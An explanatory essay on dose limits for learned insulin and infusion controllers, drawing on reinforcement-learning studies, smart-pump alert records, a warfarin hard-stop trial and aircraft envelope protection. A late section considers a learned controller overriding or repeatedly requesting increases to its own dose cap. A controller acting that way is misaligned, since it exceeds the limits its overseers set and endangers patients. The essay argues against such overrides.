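In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. The reward for glucose is 0.2 between 140 and 180 mg/dL and falls to −1 below 70 or at 220 and above. From this they subtract a soft penalty of 0.001a², where a is the dose in units per hour.

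| Dose | Penalty | Share of the 1.2 between worst and best reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 units | 0.1 | 8% |
| 20 units | 0.4 | 33% |
| 30 units | 0.9 | 75% |

Lowering glucose from 220 to 180 mg/dL raises the reward by 1.2 in a single hour, or 0.03 for each mg/dL in that range. The dose penalty exceeds 1.2 only above about 35 units. In the same range, a 10-unit dose offsets its penalty if it lowers the next reading by little more than 3 mg/dL.

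The penalties for 20 and 30 units never apply, because the system also has a hard cap of 10 units per hour. Only 2.29% of the doses in the training records exceeded this cap. Under the cap, the penalty is at most 0.1, so it can decide between doses with similar effects but can hardly prevent an overdose. The glucose reward does not help much either, because it gives −1 to a reading of 65, to a life-threatening 35 and to 250. A deeper low is therefore penalized more only if it lasts longer.

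The policy was nonetheless cautious. In the internal test records where it disagreed most with clinicians, glucose averaged 142 mg/dL. The policy recommended 1.8 units on average, while the clinicians had given 5.9. On 649 patients from other hospitals, its estimated return was −0.63, compared with −1.02 for the clinicians. That comparison deserves more weight than the larger gap on the internal test set, because Desman and colleagues had used that set to pick the best of 200 trained models. They also asked two endocrinologists to choose doses for ten of the outside patients with hindsight. The policy's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 1.90 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses differed by 2.24.

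Desman and colleagues did not test the policy without the penalty or without the cap, so it is unclear which made it cautious. The training method may have contributed more than either, since it lowers the critic's estimates for doses that are rare in the records.

### One maximum for every patient

A fixed cap was the main protection against overdose in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation in type 1 diabetes* (Deng, Arao and colleagues, 2026). The cap is 90 thousandths of a unit per minute, whatever the patient weighs:

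0.09 × 60 × 24 = 129.6 units a day

Deng and colleagues assumed that everyone weighed 60 kg because the data set contains no body weights. Adults with type 1 diabetes typically need 0.4 to 1 unit per kilogram a day, or 24 to 60 units at that weight. The cap therefore permits two to five times what a 60 kg adult typically needs, and an even larger multiple for someone lighter. Deng and colleagues describe the cap in one place as the highest rate in the data and in another as double that rate, to let the policy treat high glucose more aggressively.

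The constant cap on total insulin works out at 5.4 units an hour, which is about right for the hour after a moderate meal but far too much if sustained all day. A constant cap has to be this loose because people need short bursts of insulin at mealtimes. A cumulative cap would limit the total over a day, but the controller has none. Its policy takes only the last five hourly glucose values as input, not its own past doses, so it can't directly calculate how much insulin is still active from earlier doses (the insulin on board). The reward is the same −10 whether glucose is above 180 mg/dL or below 80 mg/dL.

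Deng and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on mathematical models they had fitted to six patients' records. Both algorithms increased time in range for all six patients compared with the patients' own dosing, and the doses seldom reached the cap. But five of the six patients mostly had high glucose, which more insulin corrects, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the controller or its cap would prevent dangerously low glucose.

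### When the filter changes every dose

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned glucose model with a safety filter. Every five minutes, the controller generates candidate dose sequences for the next hour and repeatedly predicts the glucose level under each, with simulated sensor and pump errors. It scores each sequence by the average of its worst 20% of outcomes. If the proposed dose is outside the permitted range, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted dose. Permitted doses are between 0 and 3 units and within 0.75 units of the previous dose.

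In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the filter changed every proposed dose, by an average of 1.665 units. Under normal conditions the controller delivered 46.2 units a day, or about 0.16 units per step, so the average correction was about ten times that dose. The filter was therefore more than an occasional safeguard. The limits may have been too tight, the proposals badly calibrated, or both. Action aliasing may also have contributed, because the planner applies the filter to each candidate before predicting its effect.

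The filter applied the same dose limits in all the tests, but glucose control varied widely.

| Condition | Average time in range | Average time below range | Time below range, worst fifth of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Random dose errors | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Noisy sensor | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| Doses five minutes late | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
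| 5% of readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |

When 5% of readings were lost, or about 14 of the 288 in a day, the worst-affected fifth of patients spent 9 hours a day with low glucose, up from 2.6. The average time in range reflects little of this increase, and with a noisy sensor it did not change at all. Zhang and colleagues list an explicit fallback for missing readings among the priorities for further work.

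Time below range was 10 to 20 percentage points higher for policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3 than for the planner, although all of them used the same filter. This is strong evidence that, under limits of this kind, safety depends mostly on the controller.

The limit on changes applies to reductions as well as increases. After a dose of 3 units, the pump has to give at least 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units in the next three steps before it can stop, however fast glucose is already falling. Those three doses total 4.5 units, enough to lower the example patient's glucose by 180 mg/dL.

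Two changes reduced time below range. Setting the limits according to each patient's sensitivity to insulin reduced the average from 3.8% to 3.2%, and the share of altered doses from 100% to 72%. The planner's soft objective originally minimised only the average cost. Adding penalties for uncertain predictions and bad outcomes reduced time below range for the worst-affected fifth of patients from 18.4% to 11.0% under normal conditions. Zhang and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for this second comparison, but the worst-affected patients did better with the added penalties in all five conditions.

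### Limits that held for one patient

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies that meet a safety constraint in training still meet it for other patients. They used eight algorithms that limit expected cost, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO. With each algorithm, they trained a separate policy for every combination of three age groups and three treatments (type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump), for 72 settings in total. The policies chose from a list of doses and meals, while the pump's background rate stayed fixed.

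Each policy trained on one simulated patient and then treated nine others. The criteria were more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a risk index that weights low glucose more heavily than high. Seven of the eight algorithms met both criteria on average for the training patients, with 83% to 89% of time in range, but missed both for the new patients, with 74% to 78%. The eighth performed poorly on both groups. The simulator blocked insulin doses when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL, within an hour of the previous dose, and after eight doses in a day, but these hard limits on individual doses did not prevent the worse results on new patients.

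Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a policy trained on many patients would probably transfer better. But the test is realistic for a controller that has to start dosing a patient it has no data on.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that operates while the policy is in use. It predicts glucose two hours ahead for the policy's most likely doses and flags doses predicted to push glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. On new patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the shield raised time in range by 14 percentage points for the Lagrangian version of PPO, to 93%, and by 13.5 points for CPO, to 95%. In type 1 diabetes, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 8. For patients without a pump, time in range rose with all eight algorithms, but glucose also varied more with three of them.

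The shield is still a soft limit. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the log-probability of a flagged dose, which divides the odds of choosing it by about 150, 22,000 or 3.3 million. A policy that would otherwise choose a flagged dose 90% of the time still chooses it 5.7% of the time with the smallest penalty, and about once in 2,400 decisions with the middle one. If the shield flags every dose it has checked, the probability moves to doses it has not checked.

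Kwon and colleagues prove that if the shield's glucose prediction is at most 10 mg/dL too high with probability 1 − α, a dose the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL for the next two hours with the same probability. On unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average prediction error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children, so the condition seems unlikely to hold with high probability for these groups. The shield also suspends its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it overreact.

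A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. When glucose was above 250 mg/dL and less than 2 units of insulin were on board, it forced the policy to give insulin. These doses lowered glucose too far, the lows triggered rescue meals, and glucose rose again. The rule also checked insulin on board only before the new dose, so someone with 1.9 units still active could receive a full correction in addition.

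### Two controllers with separate safety modules

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, drew doses from a bounded Beta distribution. A separate module then multiplies each dose by

(G/112.5) × (G/G_previous)²

where G is the latest glucose reading and 112.5 mg/dL is the ideal level. The module also reduces insulin at night and stops it below 80 mg/dL.

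This module can increase the policy's dose and does not cap it. If glucose has just risen from 240 to 250 mg/dL, the module multiplies the dose by 2.4. The only hard rule stops insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL, and by then earlier doses may still have most of their effect to come.

The simulated results were still good. Over ten days with each of 30 virtual patients, the median time in range was 87%, the median time below range was 0.75%, and no patient's glucose fell below 50 mg/dL. A conventional controller that received advance notice of meals kept patients in range 77% of the time. The largest dose the policy chose was 0.52 units per three-minute step, which suggests that it had learned to give moderate doses and did not depend on the limit of its range. But Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient, which avoids the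 problem that Kwon and colleagues found. Each policy needed more than 4,000 simulated days, or 11 years, of practice. Zhao and colleagues also did not test the controller without the safety module, so the module's contribution is unknown.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, wanted a module that acts before glucose is low. Their policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which the software converts to an infusion rate in units per minute:

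5 × e^(4(a − 1))

The exponential mapping gives fine control over small doses, since every output below zero means less than 5.5 units an hour. The highest output would deliver 300 units an hour. The lowest still delivers 0.1, so the policy cannot stop the pump by itself.

Protection therefore depends on the module, which simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next half hour with a learned glucose model, discards any that lead to low glucose, and picks the best of the rest. Huang and colleagues put the threshold for low glucose at 54 mg/dL in one passage and 70 in another. In simulated adults, the combined controller kept glucose in range 72.5% of the time, an improvement of 2.54% over the baseline, without more severe highs or lows.

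There are three weak points in the design. Half an hour is too short to include the peak effect of a dose that takes an hour to reach it. The module also starts work only once the model's typical error is below 15 mg/dL, so it does not protect anyone early in training. The third is the fallback for when every simulated sequence is unsafe, which multiplies the policy's dose by Zhao and colleagues' formula. If glucose has dropped from 160 to 150 mg/dL in five minutes and every sequence ends in a low, the formula gives

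(150/112.5) × (150/160)² = 1.17

During the day the fallback would then raise the dose by 17%. A fallback for predicted lows should never be able to increase insulin.

### From a bounded dose to a safe glucose level

The maximum rates in these studies differ by a factor of more than 50. The last column shows how quickly each would deliver the example patient's usual daily total of 45 units.

| Study | Limit as stated | Units per hour | Time to deliver 45 units |
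| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.09 units per minute | 5.4 | 8.3 hours |
| Desman and colleagues | 10 units per hour | 10 | 4.5 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 units per 5 minutes | 36 | 75 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 units per minute | 300 | 9 minutes |

Even the lowest of these limits does not keep glucose safe. The example patient needs a background rate of roughly 0.9 units an hour to balance the glucose the liver releases. An hour at 5.4 units delivers about 4.5 units more than that background need, which would eventually lower glucose by 180 mg/dL if the patient did not eat.

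A limit on insulin on board comes closer to what matters. Let S be the fall in glucose per extra unit. If glucose is now G, and nothing but insulin lowers it, it stays at or above 70 as long as the extra insulin on board is no more than

(G − 70)/S

For the example patient, the cap is 4.5 units at a glucose of 250 mg/dL and 1.25 units at 120 mg/dL. This is the insulin version of the cap that depends on the measured drug level. Food makes it safer because food only raises glucose.

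The formula depends on S, which varies between people and from day to day in the same person. In someone twice as sensitive, 1.25 units would lower glucose from 120 to 20 mg/dL. Zhang and colleagues attribute their adolescent patients' poor results to a sensitivity about double that of the patients with stable glucose. Exercise can also lower glucose without any new dose, and if that happens, a pump that gives only insulin can do nothing but stop delivery. A hard cap can guarantee how much insulin the pump delivers, but guaranteeing anything about glucose also requires assumptions about food, exercise and sensitivity.

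### Limits in the systems that people use

Insulin pumps had hard limits long before anyone proposed learned controllers for them. The maximum basal rate limits the continuous background infusion, and the maximum bolus limits a single dose, such as one for a meal. On several Medtronic pumps, the factory settings are 2 units an hour for the basal rate and 10 units for a bolus. Separate limits solve the problem with the single cap of 5.4 units an hour, because the background limit can be tight without blocking insulin for meals. Neither limit prevents successive doses from stacking, so automated systems often also cap insulin on board.

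OpenAPS, a free design that people with diabetes first published in 2015, uses all of these ideas. It adjusts the basal rate every few minutes, and its published defaults hold that rate below the lowest of three limits:

- the pump's own maximum basal rate
- three times the highest hourly rate in the person's normal schedule
- four times the rate scheduled for the current hour

Suppose the pump's maximum is 3 units an hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.2 and the current scheduled rate is 0.6. The three limits are then 3, 3.6 (three times the highest rate) and 2.4 (four times the current rate), so OpenAPS can set at most 2.4 units an hour. Because two of the limits are multiples of the person's scheduled rates, a small child automatically gets a lower cap than a large adult. But if someone enters a scheduled rate that is too high, both of those limits rise too.

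The default maximum for insulin on board in OpenAPS is zero. It is counted relative to the normal schedule, so the usual background infusion continues. The system can cut insulin when glucose is heading low and restore it afterwards, but it cannot build up extra insulin to treat a high. After a 4-unit meal bolus, it adds nothing until that dose has worn off. Users who want automatic correction of high glucose must set a higher maximum. With a maximum of 3 units, the extra insulin on board that the system builds up could lower the example patient's glucose by at most 120 mg/dL. The limit does not apply to boluses that people give themselves.

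CREATE, a randomised trial published in 2022, tested the OpenAPS algorithm in New Zealand. In the trial, 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes used either a phone app running the algorithm or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the app and fell from 58% to 55% without it. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial compared whole systems, so it does not show how much the limits contributed. The algorithm also follows hand-written rules rather than a learned policy.

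There is much less human evidence for learned insulin policies. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in 16 hospital patients, whose average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL without any severe lows. The trial had no comparison group, and 16 patients are too few to reveal an uncommon overdose. If one patient in 20 had a severe low under such a policy, there would still be a 44% chance of no severe lows in a trial of that size.

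## Whether people should be able to override the limit

OpenAPS users can themselves raise the system's maximum for insulin on board. Hospital infusion pumps give staff less freedom. Most modern ones hold a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs with dose limits for each, and compare every programmed dose with a soft limit and a hard limit. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) explains both. At a soft limit, the pump gives a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose to go ahead. At a hard limit, the nurse must instead enter a dose within the limits or program the pump in basic mode, outside the library. Basic mode has no dose limits, so the hard limit can't be overridden only while staff use the library.

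Suppose the invented drug has a soft limit of 15 mg/h and a hard limit of 20 mg/h. A nurse who enters 18 gets a warning and can continue, but one who types 120 instead of 12 has to start again. Cancelling the infusion makes the nurse recheck the number. A safety filter would reduce the 120 to 20 and continue, which makes sense for a learned controller but would hide a typing error.

### Three years of alerts in a neonatal unit

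*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analyses pump records of more than 370,000 starts of continuous infusions in a neonatal intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. The pumps' drug library held 158 drugs, and about 60% of its entries had a hard maximum.

| Limit reached | Alerts | Overridden | Cancelled | Reprogrammed |
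| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 | 1,724 | 369 |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Soft minimum | 5,358 | 3,500 | 1,741 | 117 |
| Hard minimum | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |

Staff overrode 79% of the soft-maximum alerts and cancelled or changed the infusion after the other 2,093. Melton and colleagues regard those 2,093 cases as likely errors prevented, because staff usually overrode the alerts.

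The hard maximum stopped 160 attempts to exceed it, about one for every 2,000 starts that used the library. Some were for 7 to 29 times the limit, and the drugs included fentanyl, morphine and insulin. The causes included misplaced decimal points, confusion between two drugs running at once, and attempts to give a single large dose through the continuous setting.

Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these stops individually and found that 15 were true discrepancies. The other five may have been attempts to prime the pump quickly, because nurses sometimes set two to four times the dose to finish priming in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. If the 20 were a random sample, about 50% to 90% of all the stops could be true discrepancies, so the hard maximum stopped roughly 80 to 145 real errors in three years. The study does not show how many of them would have injured a baby.

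It also can't show how many of the 8,075 overridden doses were mistakes. Many of the doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft limit, and alerts clustered around patients who needed unusually large doses, most often of sedatives and painkillers at the end of life. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts, including all 415 for hydromorphone, an opioid. A nurse who has dismissed the same warning hundreds of times may well dismiss it when the dose is wrong, a problem known as alert fatigue. Staff overrode 71% of alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016, a rise that is consistent with alert fatigue but too small to establish it. Doctors also override many alerts from prescribing software. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

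About 13% of infusion starts, or roughly 48,000, were in basic mode. If staff made gross errors as often there as they did when using the library, about 24 errors went through with no limit to stop them. The real number was probably lower, since staff used basic mode partly because the library lacked many of the fluids the unit gave.

### Other hospitals, other limits

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded by pumps at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers all work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. On average, staff overrode 93% of soft-limit alerts. They overrode 98% of the alerts for a large change in rate, which made up more than half of all alerts. Clinicians routinely change rates in large steps, so a rate-of-change limit probably does little good as a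 warning.

Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts but 68% of the "good catches", the study's term for alerts that led staff to reprogram the infusion. This comparison is biased toward hard limits because the study counts every attempt to pass one as a good catch, although staff may have continued some of those infusions in basic mode.

*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá in 2023, its first year of monitoring. The three studies differ far more in how often hard limits were triggered than in how staff responded to soft ones.

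| | Melton and colleagues | Souza and colleagues | Narváez-Martínez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infusions in basic mode | 13% | 4% | 34% |
| Soft-limit alerts overridden | 79% (maximum only) | 93% | not reported |
| Hard-limit stops per 1,000 library infusions | 0.6 | 22 | 237 |

Some of the 400-fold range comes from differences between patients, and perhaps from different ways of counting repeated attempts. Where each hospital set its limits probably matters too. In Bogotá, the hard limit for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and staff tried to program rates from 0.9 to 280. The highest rate, 350 times the limit, must have been a slip, but a patient in severe shock may need 0.9. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues count both as prevented errors. For the sedative midazolam, they recorded 735 hard stops and only 17 overrides,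 which suggests that the library left almost no room between the soft limit and the hard one.

### Choosing the two limits

Hospitals can test limits before using them. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, did this for a neonatal unit in Helsinki. They set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Usual doses never triggered an alert, and tenfold errors always did. The limits caught 73% of the twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors combined, but only 24% of mix-ups between the rates of two drugs.

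The misses occur because one limit has to cover a wide range of doses. The usual fentanyl dose is between 0.5 and 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so the soft limit is 2.2. A baby who should get 0.5 could get four times the intended dose without any alert. Most dosing errors may be like this, with the wrong dose still within the limit. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, cite a study of one hospital that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The researchers in that study estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

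Kuitunen and colleagues set no hard limits, because intensive care patients sometimes need more than the usual maximum. But their figures suggest that a hard limit for fentanyl could be set just below 5 micrograms per kilogram per hour. A tenfold error on the lowest usual dose gives 5, so this limit would block every tenfold error and leave doses between 2.2 and 5 to the staff's judgement. A record of past overrides could help clinicians judge whether any baby needs 5.

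More generally, the choice depends on how many alerts are real errors. Let p be that share, and let o be the share of real errors that staff would override. H is the harm from delivering a wrong dose, and D is the harm from blocking a justified one. Making a soft limit hard is worthwhile if

p × o × H > (1 − p) × D

The override rate in the neonatal unit gives an o of 0.79, although staff presumably override alerts for real errors less often. If three-quarters of alerts are errors, as in the 20 stops that Melton and colleagues reviewed, the limit should be hard whenever H is more than about 0.4 times D. If only 5% are errors, H has to be more than about 24 times D to justify a hard limit. A limit far above any usual dose therefore works best as a hard limit, while one close to usual doses works best as a soft limit unless the harm is irreversible and H is very large.

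### A trial that ended early

In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of an almost unavoidable block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, to patients already taking the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, or the other way round. The combination makes bleeding more likely. Penn Medicine calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient route. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either state that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia or phone the pharmacist. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians either to this alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which the pharmacist phoned them.

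Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. But the ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. According to a doctor's blog post that cites the full paper, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), one patient started the antibiotic three days late, another never started it, and the other two started warfarin one day and three days late. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

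In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom explains that clinicians probably got distracted and never made the phone call. The ethics board had not expected this, and had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously beneficial that the control group should not go without it.

The trial shows that a strong block changes what clinicians do and that some blocked orders are necessary, but not whether the block did more good than harm. Its main measure counts any abandoned order as a success, including one the clinician simply forgot. Compared with the pharmacist's call, the alert changed about 85 more orders out of 194, or about 21 for each delayed treatment, but nobody measured how many bleeds this prevented. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that for the patients whose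 treatment was delayed, going without the antibiotic was more dangerous than the combination would have been.

The result also applies only partly to dose limits, because the trial blocked a combination of drugs rather than a dose. Its patients received none of the second drug while the order was on hold, whereas a pump that reaches a cap can keep delivering the capped rate while staff settle the question. But if a pump cancels the whole infusion at a hard limit and the nurse is called away before entering a new dose, the patient goes without the drug in the meantime.

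### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft designers have argued over the same choice since the 1980s. On Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees, or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) with the flaps retracted, whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. Boeing's 777 also uses computers, but the pilot can override their limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, and a pilot who pushes harder can keep banking. In the terms used for training controllers, Airbus imposes a hard cap on the pilot, while Boeing imposes a soft penalty in the form of the extra force the pilot must apply.

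The best argument for Airbus's approach is that a hard limit lets people use the full range below it. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. Without the limit, the pilot has to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall, and may climb less steeply than it safely could, or stall it.

Supporters of limits that pilots cannot override cite the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines. All 155 people aboard survived. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the protections let the captain pull fully back at very low speed without the risk of stalling. The report also contains evidence for allowing overrides. In the last 50 feet, the software weakened the captain's nose-up commands, although the wing was still about 3.5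 degrees short of its maximum angle to the airflow. The aircraft hit the water harder than he intended.

Boeing's side argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a damaged aircraft is better than a crashed one. Certification rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times its design load, which is 3.75 g for a limit of 2.5 g. A hard limit prevents the pilot from using that reserve. The usual example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP whose crew lost control at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985 after one engine lost power. The plane reached peaks of 4.8 and 5.1 g during the dive, according to the Safety Board's report. Parts of the tail tore off and two people were seriously injured, but the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and everyone survived.

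At 250 metres per second, an aircraft pulling 2.5 g at the bottom of a dive follows a curve with a radius of about 4.2 km. At 5 g the radius is 1.6 km, so the extra force can save a great deal of height. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the peaks in force were brief and the crew had 9,500 feet to spare, so a gentler recovery might also have worked. An Airbus-style limit on bank would probably have prevented the dive.

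Neither accident settles the dispute, but the argument for letting pilots override the computers depends on pilots having information that the computers lack. Airbus crews can disable the protection in such cases by switching off two of the three air data units. In 2014, European regulators told crews to do this if blocked sensors made the protection push the nose down, as had happened on an A321. Hospital staff often have information that a pump lacks, since they can see that a patient is in pain or barely breathing. They also usually have more time than a pilot, so they can ask a colleague before exceeding a limit.

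### Who may exceed which limit

For the invented drug, designers could give staff a soft limit of 8 mg/h (the robust cap) and a hard limit of 20 mg/h (the typical patient's cap). A learned controller would have to stay within 8 mg/h until staff raised its limit.

| Rate | Learned controller | One clinician | Two clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 8 mg/h | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 to 20 mg/h | no | yes, after a blood test | yes |
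| Above 20 mg/h | no | no | yes, for a set time |

The last row is there because some patients may clear the drug unusually fast. A patient with a clearance of 4 litres per hour needs 24 mg/h to reach the target, and a limit that nobody could exceed would leave that patient undertreated. If only high levels are dangerous, lowering the rate needs no such restrictions, and any member of staff should be able to reduce or stop the infusion immediately.

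If a pump with a soft limit of 8 mg/h asked for confirmation at every hourly decision, the typical patient, who needs 12 mg/h, would set off 24 pointless alerts a day. One override should instead raise the limit for that patient until a stated time. For example, after a blood test has ruled out slow clearance, a clinician could raise the controller's cap to 20 mg/h for two days. The override should expire because clearance can drop if the patient's liver starts to fail. The pumps that Melton and colleagues studied could not allow for individual patients, so one patient could set off hundreds of alerts.

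Requiring a second person helps only if that person checks independently. Two people who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if they check separately, but a second person who trusts the first adds nothing. The Joint Commission therefore asks the two people to work separately when a drug is not in the library or has a non-standard concentration. In Helsinki, failure to double-check the rate contributed to 9 of the 21 rate errors that Kuitunen and colleagues examined.

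In the Pennsylvania trial, phoning the pharmacist was in effect an override by a second person, and orders were apparently lost at that step. Software can avoid this by sending the request automatically and repeating it until somebody answers, while the pump continues at the highest rate already permitted. In an emergency, one clinician could exceed the limit for a few minutes while the second is on the way.

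Pumps already keep most of the necessary records. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* describes pumps that log every breach of a soft or hard limit. A useful record of an override would also include the reason, the people who approved it and the patient's later drug levels, so that the hospital can learn whether the higher dose was right. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues point out that basic mode, which operates outside the drug library, does not identify the drug, so the riskiest way to bypass a limit is also the least well recorded. A pump with a learned controller should switch the controller off whenever staff leave the library.

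The Joint Commission notes that frequent alerts may mean a limit needs review. Raising the limit is not always the right response. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, warn that hospitals often set broad limits to reduce alarms, which leaves room for overtreatment. They suggest keeping limits narrow for most patients and using software to identify groups who regularly need more.

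### Whether a learned controller should override anything

Mamdani and colleagues knew of no artificial intelligence in smart pumps when they wrote in March 2026, so there is no experience from hospital pumps of a learned controller overriding its cap. The argument against allowing it is still strong. The controller would rely on the same critic whose overestimates the cap guards against, so it would be most likely to override the cap when the critic's estimate was most wrong. If the designers penalized the controller for each override, the cap would become a soft penalty.

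The best case for allowing an override is a patient who needs more drug when no clinician is available, perhaps at home or during the night. Designers can provide for this in advance with a fixed rule, such as raising the cap from 8 to 12 mg/h once two blood tests have ruled out slow clearance. The cap then depends on the patient's state, not on the controller's evaluation of the larger dose, and designers can check it for every patient in the range before anyone uses it.

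People should still be able to overrule the controller itself. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic infusion in simulation, on a laboratory bench and in two pigs. Their controller follows a conventional formula and does not learn. For clinical use, they recommend that staff be able to take over immediately. They also suggest that after a fault the pump could sound an alarm and switch to a fixed rate within set limits.

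A controller could also be allowed to ask staff for a higher limit, but alert fatigue makes their approval a weaker safeguard. If staff approved requests as often as they override soft-limit alerts, about 93% of the time, and judged each request independently, they would approve at least one of two requests 99.5% of the time. In practice, the controller could then override its own limit. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how often the controller may ask, showing staff the latest drug level beside each request, and ensuring that no request from the controller can raise the 20 mg/h limit.

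## Where to enforce the limit and how to check it

Even if no request can raise the 20 mg/h limit, designers have to decide where to enforce it. The four main options are the policy's neural network, a software filter that checks the network's output, the pump's firmware (the program that drives the motor), and hardware that cannot deliver more than the limit. A limit in any of these places stops a policy that has learned to overdose, but its location determines which other faults it keeps working through.

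### Four places for a cap

A policy with a tanh or Beta output cannot produce a rate above its maximum, whatever its weights are. But later code can still make the rate 60 times too large by treating a rate per hour as a rate per minute. A filter after the conversion catches this error, but not a transmission error on the way to the pump. The pump's firmware can reject the garbled command because it checks each rate just before the motor turns. If the firmware has a bug, only a hardware limit can stop an excessive rate.

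| Fault | Cap in the policy | Cap in a filter | Cap in firmware | Cap in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The critic overvalues large doses | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Code after the policy converts units wrongly | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| A garbled command reaches the pump | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| The firmware has a bug | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| The drug is twice as strong as its label | fails | fails | fails | fails |

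No cap protects against the last fault, because a pump controls only the volume of solution it delivers. A motor that can push at most 10 mL/h limits the drug rate to 20 mg/h if the solution contains 2 mg/mL, but to 40 mg/h if it contains 4 mg/mL.

Hardware can also limit the total dose. A syringe that holds 60 mg can raise the typical patient's level by at most 3 mg/L and the slow clearer's by 3.75 mg/L. Even if the motor ran out of control while either patient was at the target of 6 mg/L, the level would stay below 10 mg/L. But at 12 mg/h, staff would have to change the syringe every five hours, and they could make a mistake each time.

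A hardware limit can't adjust to the patient's state, so it can't replace a filter. For the typical patient, the filter could apply the hourly cap, which depends on the measured level. The firmware could enforce the rolling limit of 90 mg in any six hours, which needs no measurement. If the sensor stuck, the hourly cap would fail, but the six-hour limit would still hold.

### The Therac-25 had no independent limit on its beam

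The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No authority officially investigated the accidents, and the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

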